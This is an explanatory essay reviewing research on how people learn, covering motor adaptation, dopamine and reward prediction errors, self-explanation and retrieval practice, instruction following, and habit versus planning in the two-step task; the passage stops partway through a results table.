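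Researchers also disagree about whether adaptation depends on success at the task. According to *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, missing the target drives both adaptation and strategy, so a good strategy leaves less error for adaptation to correct. There may also be more than one unconscious process. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* describes an experiment that delayed the feedback by 1.5 seconds, which almost abolishes ordinary adaptation, and changed the rotation gradually to make a deliberate strategy hard to use. The paper concludes that people can also learn to choose a different movement without realising it.

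### Does skill depend on knowing facts?

If people use a strategy even in a task this simple, knowledge may matter a great deal in sport. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who also worked on the aiming experiments of 2006 and 2014, argue that a skill has two parts. One is knowing what to do, such as when to play a drop shot instead of a groundstroke in tennis. The other is the precision and smoothness that come with practice, which they call motor acuity. Acuity may not require knowledge of facts, but they think acuity alone is not a skill.

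Stanley and Krakauer take one of their arguments from Aristotle, who observed that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose. A clown, for example, shows skill by deliberately tripping at the right moment. Stanley and Krakauer infer that skilled actions are under the person's rational control, which requires at least knowing how to begin them.

Stanley and Krakauer also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught people with amnesia to use unfamiliar tools. The patients got better from day to day, but only when somebody explained the tools again each day. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that patients like H.M. improve their acuity without really acquiring skills. A healthy person, by contrast, could notice that a certain posture helps, remember it and build on it.

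Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, finds the argument compelling, but van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that it still treats knowledge and skill as separate kinds of thing. Part of the dispute is about what counts as knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer allow that a boxer may know how to fight a left-hander even if he can describe it only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how". With a definition this broad, it is hard to imagine a skill that would count against their argument.

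It is easier to test the narrower claim that people can use what they are told to improve a movement. Wang, Bao and Tays (2019), in *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning*, had people practise reaching towards imaginary targets with a normal cursor, then rotated the cursor's movement by 30 degrees. The practice helped only when the experimenters pointed out that the same strategy would work again. These people did better at the start but still had to adapt gradually. It seems a coach's advice can help with a free throw in a similar way.

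### Learning from rewards

Now suppose the experimenter hides the cursor and the volunteer learns only whether she has hit the target. This is reinforcement learning, and the simplest version of it keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward a given reach will bring:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is the reward she receives, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $r - V$ is the reward prediction error, the difference between the received and expected reward. Suppose she happens to reach 30 degrees to the right and hits the target, for a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of that reach rises from 0 to 0.10. After a second hit it is 0.19, and after a third it is 0.27. A miss would then lower it to 0.24. As the value of a reach rises, she becomes more likely to choose it again.

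With this formula, unlike the adaptation formula, a single miss doesn't show her whether to go left or right next time. It shows only that the reach was a bad choice, so she has to explore.

Some neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave as if they signal the reward prediction error. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that had to touch a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of these neurons produced a burst of activity just after the monkey received fruit juice. After several days of training, they produced the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their activity dropped below its normal level at the moment the juice was due.

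To explain this timing, Schultz and colleagues used a version of the prediction error that compares one moment with the next:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$V_t$ now stands for all the reward that the animal expects from time $t$ onwards, and $\gamma$ still makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and the juice is worth 1. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. A trained monkey expects nothing until the light comes on. Its expectation then jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If the juice doesn't come, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. These values match the burst, the lack of a response and the dip.

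This kind of error also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of an attempt caused its result. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and reaches a dead end many steps later. If the rat has learned a value for each position, the error turns negative as soon as the rat moves to a worse one, before it reaches the dead end. But the signal is a single number that doesn't distinguish between types of reward. The neurons responded the same way to apple and juice, so an animal that learned only from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty.

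### Dopamine without reward

A dopamine signal during a movement is not necessarily a sign of reinforcement learning. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a port on the left or the right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the lower front part of the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia, dopamine followed the reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, however, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

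The signal in the tail did depend on how predictable the movement was. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues call it an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its habits predicted that action. For example, the error for going left after a low sound is large when a mouse goes left half the time, and small once it goes left nine times out of ten.

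This dopamine signal strengthens whatever the animal did, good or bad. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. In a computer model, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its random choices. A learner with both signals did better than one with only the reward signal. It learned the right choice from the reward signal, and then repetition made that choice stable.

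The mice's behaviour was consistent with this. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and had a consistent effect only once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. Choosing a port is simpler than learning a new movement, though larger dopamine signals were also followed by movements along more similar paths. A player who repeats a shot hundreds of times might strengthen it partly through repetition alone, but nobody has shown this in people.

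Dopamine may also be involved in learning about things other than rewards and actions. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral cue followed another, and found that it also tracked errors in predicting the next cue. Rewards may affect movement without dopamine as well. *Pharmacological Dopamine Manipulation Does Not Alter Reward-Based Improvements in Memory Retention* reports that drugs acting on dopamine did not change how much rewards helped people retain a rotation they had learned.

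### Learning a reach from reward alone

Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015), in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, tested whether people could learn a rotated reach from hits and misses. The rotation was only 15 degrees, and for some groups it grew by one degree every 20 attempts. A sudden large rotation could have left people with only misses to learn from. Even when the rotation grew gradually, some people fell so far behind that they stopped getting rewards and stopped exploring. Therrien and colleagues therefore rewarded people in another group for any reach that went further in the right direction than the average of their last ten.

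Healthy young adults learned the reach either with a visible cursor or, without one, from hits and misses. When the experimenters then removed all feedback for 100 attempts, the hit-and-miss group drifted back less than the cursor group. The basketball players in headphones had also kept their improvement better.

Twelve people with a degenerating cerebellum then tried both kinds of learning. With only hit-or-miss feedback, they learned part of the reach on average and kept almost all of what they had learned. With a visible cursor, they corrected for nearly the whole rotation but learned nothing that lasted. Their hands set off almost straight towards the target, then curved away as they steered by watching the cursor. When the cursor disappeared, they immediately went back to their old reach.

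This is good evidence that learning from reward can survive damage that disrupts learning from errors. It is weaker evidence about how much the patients can learn from reward, which varied a lot from one to another. Therrien and colleagues explained the variation with a simple model of each reach:

$$y_t = x_t + e_t + m_t$$

$x_t$ is the direction the person currently thinks is right, $e_t$ is a variation she tries out and knows about, and $m_t$ is noise in the movement that she doesn't know about. After a reward she adds $e_t$ to $x_t$, and otherwise she changes nothing. Suppose she thinks 10 degrees is right and tries 9, but noise pushes her hand 4 degrees further, to 13. She gets a reward, so she changes her estimate to 9 degrees, which is further from the answer. The more noise there is, the more often a reward moves her estimate in the wrong direction. When Therrien and colleagues fitted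 the model to their data, the patients explored about as much as healthy people of their age but had noisier movements.

Noise doesn't seem to fully explain the patients' difficulty. In *Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals*, healthy people also failed to learn the full rotation when the experimenters made their reaches very noisy, but they still learned faster than the patients. The cerebellum may therefore have some part in learning from reward. *Beyond Motor Noise* considers what else might impair these patients' learning. It also points out that rewards can strongly affect adaptation, which is another reason to doubt a strict division of labour between the cerebellum and the basal ganglia.

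### How much of motor learning is reinforcement learning?

People can learn a new reach from a hit-or-miss signal alone, and they retain that learning well. But when they can see their errors, adaptation and deliberate aiming account for most of the early improvement in the rotation task, and neither needs a reward. Karpathy said that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor tasks, but motor learning isn't only reinforcement learning, even for movements as simple as a reach.

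The rotation task may make reinforcement learning look less important than it is. Every volunteer already knows how to reach, so adaptation only has to recalibrate an old skill. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* compares this to a basketball player who keeps up the force of her movements as she tires. Someone who has never thrown a ball has no accurate movement to recalibrate. Therrien and colleagues point out that many everyday tasks don't show the learner an error at each moment. A child on a swing can feel that she is going higher, but nothing shows her how many more degrees she should have bent her knees, so reward probably matters more in tasks like this.

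Reward could also work through the other processes. Taylor and colleagues found that people changed their aim more often after a miss, as one would expect if success and failure helped them choose a strategy. They suggest that adaptation and strategy first bring a person to a successful movement, and reward then helps preserve it. The basketball players who practised with both kinds of feedback improved at once and kept the improvement, which fits this suggestion.

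## How do people learn from reading, instruction and reflection?

When Mazzoni and Krakauer explained the rotated cursor to their volunteers and told them where to aim, the volunteers hit the target at once. People often learn from words this way, such as when they hear the rules of a game or read a proof.

Psychologists have measured fairly precisely when learning from reading, instruction and reflection works, but know much less about how. For learning from reward, the prediction error gives the size of the change after each attempt. Nobody has a comparable formula for what changes in a student who reads a sentence. According to *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing*, neuroscientists who study learning have concentrated on reinforcement and paid relatively little attention to instruction, which may partly explain the gap.

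### Explaining a text to oneself

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) studied how eighth-grade pupils learned from a textbook passage on blood circulation. The passage covered 22 parts of the circulatory system but gave the function of only half of them. For example, readers learned that the septum divides the heart into two sides but had to work out why the heart needs a divider.

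Fourteen pupils read the 101 sentences one at a time and explained each one aloud. The experimenter also asked them what the parts were for. Ten other pupils read the passage twice without prompts. One pupil in the explaining group compared the septum to a wall that stops the blood from getting mixed up, an idea that wasn't in the passage.

All the pupils took a test before and after reading. The explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the rereaders' by 22. On the harder questions, such as why a hole in the septum would make oxygen distribution less efficient, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5.

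Some of this difference may be due to study time. Chi and colleagues intended both groups to study for about the same time, but the explainers averaged just over two hours and the rereaders just over one. The questions about function may also have drawn the explainers' attention to what the test would cover.

All the explainers heard those questions, so comparing them with each other is informative. Four pupils who explained a lot made 87 inferences on average and improved by 33 points on the harder questions, while four who explained little made 29 and improved by 17. Perhaps keener pupils both explained more and learned more. General ability seems a less likely cause of the difference, because the five explainers with the best school achievement scores and the five with the worst both gained about 30 points overall.

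The explanations didn't have to be accurate to be useful. About 30% of the inferences were wrong even among the pupils who explained the most. Lombrozo suggests that a false explanation can still help, for instance by leading someone to notice that two of her beliefs conflict. However, *Eliciting explanations* (2016) describes a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning but reduced others.

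### New knowledge without new information

The pupil who thought of a wall was combining what she had just read with what she already knew. In a sense, the pupils already had much of what they learned. Chi and colleagues traced 41% of the explainers' inferences to combining the current sentence with earlier ones, and 30% to combining it with everyday or background knowledge.

Lombrozo resolves this paradox by pointing out that the same information can be easy or hard to use, depending on its form. For example, it is harder to tell whether a number is odd or even when it is written in Roman numerals. Thinking can put knowledge into a form that a person can act on or reason with.

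In one of her examples, everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris, though few people see this immediately. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah. That means everyone loves someone, and so everyone loves everyone.

Mental simulation can draw on knowledge that people struggle to put into words. If three interlocking gears stand in a row and the left one turns clockwise, most people work out which way the right one turns by picturing them. Analogy can also help, as when Darwin drew conclusions about natural selection from what he knew of selective breeding. In an experiment that Lombrozo describes, people who compared two groups of robots were more likely to discover a subtle rule that separated them. Because they could see the robots, they weren't learning from thought alone, and Lombrozo notes that most experiments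 on analogy have this limitation.

Deduction from true premises always gives a true conclusion, but the other kinds of thinking may not. People tend to prefer explanations with few underlying causes, which misleads them when an event has many. They may picture a moving object correctly in one situation and wrongly in another. They also overestimate how well they understand devices such as zips until they try to explain them.

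In Lombrozo's strangest case, a person learns by rationalizing. A child checks inside her shoes before putting them on because she has seen her parents do it. When someone asks why, she says she is looking for spiders. That wasn't her reason, but if it was her parents' reason, she has learned why they check.

Thinking can also correct mistakes. In one study, people evaluated arguments without knowing that they had made some of them earlier, and they rejected about two thirds of their own invalid ones. More thinking isn't always better, though, at least for language models. A preprint Lombrozo co-wrote, mentioned on the podcast Many Minds, describes cases in which prompting a model to reason step by step makes it perform worse.

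### Recalling instead of rereading

A student can also learn by trying to remember what she has read. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 120 students two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. After reading both, each student spent seven minutes rereading one passage and another seven writing down whatever she could remember of the other, without being told what she had missed.

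Students who took a final test five minutes later remembered 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. Students who took it a week later remembered more of the passage they had practised recalling (56%) than of the one they had reread (42%).

In a second experiment, 180 students studied one passage over four periods:

| What the students did | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
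|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage were the most confident that they would remember it in a week. A learner who chose a method by how well it seemed to be working, or by an immediate test, would have chosen reading alone, which was the worst method.

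The recall periods in this experiment lasted ten minutes and the reading periods five, so the students who recalled three times spent longer on the passage. Extra time can't explain the result of the first experiment, because its periods were equal. The gap between 56% and 61% is small enough that it could be due to chance, so a single attempt at recall may provide most of the benefit. The tests counted how many of a passage's 30 ideas the students could reproduce, and someone can reproduce an idea without understanding it.

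The benefit showed up only later, as it did for the basketball players who got hit-or-miss feedback on each shot. But the students got no reward or correction from anyone, and they never again saw the roughly 30% of the passage that they had failed to recall. Extra exposure to the text can't explain the benefit either, because the rereaders had far more of it. Retrieving a memory must somehow strengthen it, but the experiment doesn't identify the signal responsible.

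### What prior knowledge does

People remember a strange passage of prose much better if they have a relevant framework for understanding it. Psychologists call such a framework a schema. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and their colleagues reported that schemas can also greatly speed up learning in rats.

Researchers taught rats where to dig for six flavours of food in an arena 1.6 metres square. A rat tasted a flavour, such as banana, in a start box, then had to run to the place where more of it was buried. The rats needed weeks to learn the six places well. The researchers then replaced two of the flavours with new ones in new places, and let the rats find each new flavour just once. The rats remembered both places a day later. In a similar task with new flavours and places every day, rats' memories had clearly faded within 90 minutes.

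Two days after that single lesson, the researchers destroyed most of the hippocampus in ten of the rats. These rats still remembered the new places but couldn't learn any others. H.M., by contrast, had lost memories going back to about three years before his operation.

To test whether the rats had simply become good at this sort of task, the researchers moved them to another room with new flavours and a new layout. Even the rats with an intact hippocampus learned about as slowly as they had at first, so their earlier gains came from knowing a particular arena.

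This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of complementary learning systems theory, in which the cortex always learns slowly. A follow-up, *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), found that learning new flavour-place pairs increased the activity of certain genes in part of the prefrontal cortex. Drugs acting on this area could prevent both new learning and the recall of old pairs.

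Rudy and Sutherland proposed another explanation for the original result, which was that the memories may have needed only enough time to stabilise within cells, without becoming independent of the hippocampus in the way the researchers thought. Tse, Langston and colleagues replied in *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* that time was not the only factor.

It isn't obvious how a schema would speed up learning. The rats' knowledge of the arena didn't predict where a new flavour would be, so they must have benefited in a different way from the small network that learned about robins and penguins. In that network, a lesson that agreed with existing predictions would produce a small error and do little damage to what the network had already learned.

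### Following a new instruction

Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts in human lateral prefrontal cortex*, tested how well people perform a task they have never tried before. Each task combined three rules. In one task, people decided whether each of two words named something sweet, then pressed a button with the left index finger if the two answers were the same or the left middle finger if they differed. Four possible questions, four ways of combining the answers and four fingers made $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ tasks.

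Fourteen adults practised four of the tasks for two hours, which gave them experience with all twelve rules. They then performed those four tasks and the 60 new ones in a brain scanner, with only three trials of each new task. They got more than 90% of the trials on new tasks right, while guessing between two fingers would have given 50%.

Cole and colleagues also trained a program to recognise four of the rules from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front and side of the brain, during the practised tasks. The program could recognise the same rules during the new tasks. People therefore seem to prepare for a new task by reusing the brain activity patterns for familiar rules. The experiment is less informative about instructions that contain an unfamiliar concept, because the participants already knew what "sweet" meant and had practised every rule.

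Instructions are efficient because they can pick out the right behaviour from a huge number of possibilities. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012), in *Rapid instructed task learning*, compare trial and error to a search. If a learner could respond to any of four shapes with any of four actions, there would be 16 possible tasks. A learner who tried them in random order would need 8.5 attempts on average to find the right one, whereas one sentence of instruction could identify it. Learning checkers from rewards alone would be far harder, since the player would have to discover both the legal moves and the aim of the game.

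Other primates are mostly much worse at this. Macaques can need weeks or months to learn to respond when two pictures match, whereas a person can do it immediately after hearing the rule. There are exceptions, such as Kanzi, a bonobo who correctly followed most of the new spoken requests researchers gave him, for example to put his ball on some pine needles.

The review also describes patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex who seemed to understand and remember instructions but could not carry them out. H.M., by contrast, could follow instructions but not remember them later. Following an instruction therefore seems to depend on a different part of the brain from remembering it later.

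People's ability to carry out new instructions also depends on how much else they are holding in working memory, according to *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)*. Being generally prepared for a new task doesn't seem to help much. In four experiments reported in *It's Hard to Prepare for Task Novelty*, Chai, Palenciano and colleagues (2025) found that warning people that the next task would be new didn't improve their performance.

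As people practise a new task, activity tends to fall in the frontal network and rise in regions involved in movement and habits. *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice* describes Ramamoorthy and Verguts's model of this change, in which a frontal system learns quickly from instructions but acts slowly. The frontal system guides early performance, and a habit system that learns slowly but acts quickly gradually takes over. This arrangement works well as long as the instructions are right.

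### When the instruction is false

In 2009, Bradley Doll, Michael Frank and their colleagues tested how false instructions affect learning. They told people that a poor symbol was a good choice, then had them learn by trial and error which of several symbols tended to win. Many kept favouring the poor symbol even though their own results should have put them off it.

People might learn the symbol's true value and then ignore it out of trust in the experimenter. Doll and colleagues found more support for the idea that the instruction distorts the learning itself, so that wins with the recommended symbol count for more and losses count for less. The earlier formula for learning from reward can represent this if it has one learning rate for wins, $\alpha_+$, and another for losses, $\alpha_-$. For a symbol that wins 40% of the time, the estimated value $V$ levels off on average when the two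 kinds of change balance:

$$0.4\,\alpha_+(1-V)=0.6\,\alpha_-V$$

If the two rates are equal, $V$ settles at 0.4, which is the right value. But if $\alpha_+$ is 0.2 and $\alpha_-$ is 0.05, it settles at about 0.73. The person would then prefer this symbol to one that wins 60% of the time, and more practice wouldn't correct the mistake.

The prefrontal cortex seems to contribute to this bias. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* reports that people took longer to learn that an instruction was false when they received electrical stimulation intended to increase activity there. The mental control that helps people follow instructions can therefore also make them slower to abandon false ones.

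Instructions affect some learning systems more than others. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, people learned which of two cues predicted something unpleasant and were then told that the cues had swapped roles. Activity in part of the striatum changed to match the instruction before they had experienced the swap. The amygdala, which is important for learning about threats, did not show this change.

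These findings make it hard to treat learning from instruction and learning from reward as separate. A reward prediction error depends on what someone expects, and what other people tell them can change that expectation or how the error affects their learning.

### What an engineer could use

Engineers can copy the conditions under which people study well by having a model explain each part of a text, try to recall it without access to the text, and connect it with material from its earlier training. They have tried some of this by training models on notes the models wrote about a text. They could also copy Roediger and Karpicke's delayed test, because the study method that gave the best results on an immediate test gave the worst a week later.

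Engineers can't copy the rule by which studying changes the brain, because nobody knows it. Researchers wrote a program called Cascade that simulated the findings of a study by Chi and colleagues, in which the better physics students explained worked examples to themselves more often. Cascade describes the steps in a student's reasoning in fair detail, but it doesn't specify how to change the billions of weights in a language model.

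Hypothesis testing may also be part of the algorithm. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* reports that rats and people both discovered rules by trying one hypothesis after another, rather than by learning the right action for every combination of cues. This can save a lot of work. If each picture has four features and each feature has two forms, there are 16 pictures to learn about. A learner who assumes that only one feature matters has eight rules to test, two for each feature. Hypothesis testing also explains why performance can improve suddenly, when the learner reaches the right rule. But a student who reads Euclid's proof has no such short list of hypotheses, and the theory would also need to explain where her ideas come from.

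Dupoux and colleagues suggest that learning through communication and imagination could become possible once a controller coordinates learning by observation and by action. But a system that learned from its own explanations would still need a way to deal with false ones. Chi's pupils learned well despite making many wrong inferences, but the experiment doesn't show how they avoided being misled or how often they were misled.

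## Do people use reinforcement learning when they solve problems?

A student who gets a sum wrong, tries another method and gets it right has learned something from the outcome. She may have worked out why the first method failed, remembered which method worked, or simply become more inclined to use the second method. Karpathy doubts that people use reinforcement learning much to solve problems. His doubt is most plausible if the term means only this last kind of learning. Psychologists have spent about twenty years trying to distinguish these kinds of learning, mostly with tasks much simpler than a sum.

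### Habits and plans

A model-free learner stores a value or a habit for each action and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. A model-based learner stores what each action tends to lead to and uses that to work out the best action when it has to choose. Both count as reinforcement learning in the technical literature, although few people would use that name for planning a route with a map.

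Suppose a driver's usual road to work has been quick for months, and she hears on the radio that a bridge on it has closed. A model-based learner would take another road that morning, while a purely model-free learner would set off as usual and change her route only after some bad journeys.

Experimenters test animals for this difference by putting them off a reward. Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food then press it less, but rats with very long training keep pressing.

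Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, linked planning to the prefrontal cortex and habits to the dorsolateral (upper and outer) part of the striatum. Habits rely on stored values, which take very little computation to use but adjust slowly when the world changes. Planning makes better use of limited experience but takes more computation. They suggested that when the two systems disagree, the brain relies on whichever is likely to be more accurate at that moment. This would help explain the rats' behavior, since stored values become more reliable with long training.

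### The two-step task

People can plan and form habits at the same time, so a single choice rarely shows whether it came from planning or habit. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task in which the two strategies sometimes lead to opposite choices.

Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds. Each round began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, while B did the reverse. On either screen, the player chose between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

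Suppose a player chooses A, which rarely leads to the blue screen, but this time she lands there and wins. A model-free learner will tend to choose A again because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner will tend to switch to B, which leads to the blue screen more often.

The difference is easy to calculate. A model-based learner values each first choice by where it leads:

$$Q(A)=0.7\,V_{\text{pink}}+0.3\,V_{\text{blue}},\qquad Q(B)=0.3\,V_{\text{pink}}+0.7\,V_{\text{blue}}$$

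$V_{\text{pink}}$ and $V_{\text{blue}}$ are the values of the best symbol on each screen. Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and a win raises the value it affects to 0.6. For the model-free learner, A is now worth 0.6 and B is still worth 0.5. For the model-based learner, the blue screen is worth 0.6, which makes A worth 0.53 and B worth 0.57. If the win had come on the pink screen, both learners would have preferred A.

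The players' choices fitted a mixture of the two strategies. Daw and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave to each kind of value, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. With these weights, a win on the blue screen still favours A, but by less (0.57 to 0.53) than a win on the pink screen (0.59 to 0.51). The players differed a good deal. Fourteen of the seventeen clearly tended to repeat rewarded choices, ten clearly took the rare transitions into account, and seven did both.

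Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to follow the model-free prediction error alone. Instead it seemed to follow a blend of model-free and model-based errors, in roughly the proportions that fitted the players' choices, which is a problem for the idea of a separate model-free system. But a later analysis found flaws in how earlier studies had calculated the blend, and found no sign of a model-free error in that region.

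Other evidence suggests that the brain learns about more than reward. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) found one brain signal for errors in predicting reward and a separate one for errors in predicting what situation an action would lead to. A learner could use the second signal to build a model of the task, even when no money is at stake.

It is also unclear whether the model-free part of people's choices in this task is habit. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), Gillan, Otto and colleagues had 90 people play two simplified versions of the task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Every choice cost one cent. After 200 rounds, the players learned that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn them nothing. A player acting from habit would keep paying a cent to try for them.

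The more model-based a player had been, the better she was at stopping. But players who had shown a stronger model-free effect were no worse at stopping than the others, although we would expect them to be worse if that effect measured the strength of their habits.

### What clearer instructions changed

The two-step task is confusing to play. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare used a version of it to study habits and found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither strategy explains. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, according to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* Drawing on a version for children, they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story. In one version, the player was a musician who travelled by magic carpet to play for genies on two mountains, and the story gave a reason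 for the rare transitions.

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) expected the story to reduce the confusion, but not to remove all the evidence of model-free learning. But their paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, reports that people's choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence.

They also showed with simulations that a player who plans with a wrong model of the task can look partly model-free. For example, a player who chooses A and wins on the blue screen might think A has started leading to blue, and so choose A again. She is planning, but an experimenter who assumes she understands the task will attribute her choice to reinforcement.

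This explanation probably doesn't cover everything. The two story versions had only 45 players between them, and when other researchers repeated the magic carpet version with 59 people, they found the usual mixture of strategies. Leaving out the players who failed a question about the rules made no real difference. The model-free effect was also somewhat larger when each symbol always appeared on the same side of the screen, so that choosing it always meant pressing the same key.

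In another experiment, by contrast, the experimenters at first told 67 healthy volunteers almost nothing. During the first 300 rounds, the volunteers tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded. After 900 rounds, only ten were clearly planning. The experimenters then explained the task's structure to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan, compared with one of the 16 who received no explanation.

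People therefore seem to rely on reward when they don't know how a situation works, and a short explanation can help them more than hundreds of attempts. But people don't always use what they know about a task's structure. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) found signs in people's mouse movements that they knew how a task worked, even though their choices didn't reflect it.

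### Working memory and habit instead of value

None of these experiments shows what a "model-free" choice consists of. Researchers usually assume that the brain keeps a running estimate of each action's value and corrects it using the reward prediction error. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this assumption on data from 594 people in seven datasets and concluded that it was wrong, at least for her task.

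In the task, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, and saw after each key press whether they had been right. They learned between two and six pictures at once, and each picture came up 10 to 15 times. They were close to perfect almost immediately with two pictures but improved gradually with six, as one would expect if they were learning by small adjustments.

Working memory can explain why people learned quickly with two pictures, because two answers are easy to keep in mind. The question was what people used instead when there were too many answers to remember.

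Collins examined people's mistakes to find out. Each picture had two wrong keys. Suppose the second key is right for the cow, and a player has already pressed the first key twice and been told it was wrong both times. If she gets the cow wrong again, she should be more likely to press the third key than the first, because two failures have lowered the first key's value.

When there were few pictures, people avoided their old mistakes. With six, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that went up to six pictures. In two of the datasets, people's late errors with many pictures tended to be ones they had already made more often. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people careless enough to make such errors would have learned much less than the participants did.

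Standard models that combined working memory with value learning could not reproduce the pattern, even when Collins let the value learner ignore failures completely. What worked was to replace the value learner with a habit process that grows stronger whatever the outcome. The probability $\pi$ of pressing each key is then a blend:

$$\pi=\rho\,\pi_{\text{memory}}+(1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{habit}}$$

The weight $\rho$ falls when there are more pictures than the player can keep in mind. For someone who can hold three, it is half as large with six pictures as with three. The memory part stores the right key after a single success, but the record fades with every trial spent on other pictures. The habit part follows this rule:

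$$H\leftarrow H+\alpha\,(1-H)$$

This is the formula for learning a value with the reward $r$ replaced by 1, as if every key press had been correct. With three keys, the strength of each starts at one third. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the player presses a wrong key, the standard formula would lower the key's value from 0.33 to 0.30, but this formula raises its habit strength from 0.33 to 0.40. In the model that fitted best when feedback was always truthful, an error still strengthened the habit, though it could do so less than a success did.

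A habit like this cannot learn a task alone, because it makes a player more likely to repeat whatever she has done before, good or bad. When Collins simulated it on a choice between two options, it scored no better than chance, even when one option was much better. Working memory alone isn't enough either, unless there is very little to remember.

The combination works because memory influences which keys the player presses, and those presses strengthen the habit. Suppose that, guided by memory, a player presses the right key for the cow eight times and one of the wrong keys twice. With $\alpha=0.1$, the habit strength reaches 0.71 for the right key and 0.46 for the wrong key she tried, compared with 0.33 for the key she never pressed. Even if she then forgets the feedback, she will still tend to press the right key. In Collins's simulations, even a memory that held only the latest result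 for each option was enough to give the habit a sensible preference.

This also suggests why value learning has fitted so many experiments. When there are only two options, a player who mostly picks the better one forms a habit of picking it, which looks much like having learned its value. Collins could distinguish habit from value learning because her task had more than one wrong answer.

People may not have needed to average rewards when the feedback was always accurate, so Collins included a dataset of 34 people in which the right key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. The combination of memory and habit fitted best there too. The result also held across quite different groups, including children from the age of eight and people with schizophrenia.

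Whether this refutes reinforcement learning depends on how the term is defined. In the broad sense, the players did learn by reinforcement, since they found the right keys from feedback alone. Collins rejects the standard account of how they did it. She can't rule out that value learning makes a small contribution. A model with memory, habit and value reproduced the pattern of errors, though it fitted the data less well once she allowed for its extra complexity. In other experiments, people tested long after they had learned, when working memory could no longer help, made choices consistent with the standard account.

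### What a running average leaves out

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion by a very different method in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. They had 862 people choose repeatedly between four options, each giving between 1 and 100 points. Each option's reward drifted over the 150 trials of a game, so a good option could become a poor one.

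They then compared models by how well each predicted the choices of people it had not been fitted to. The best conventional model kept a running estimate of each option's value, let the estimates for unchosen options fade, and allowed for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It predicted 60.6% of choices, where guessing would give 25%. A general-purpose neural network predicted 68.3%.

To find out what the conventional model lacked, Eckstein and colleagues replaced its parts with small neural networks, a few at a time:

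| What the model could use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Standard formula for updating each value | 60.6% |
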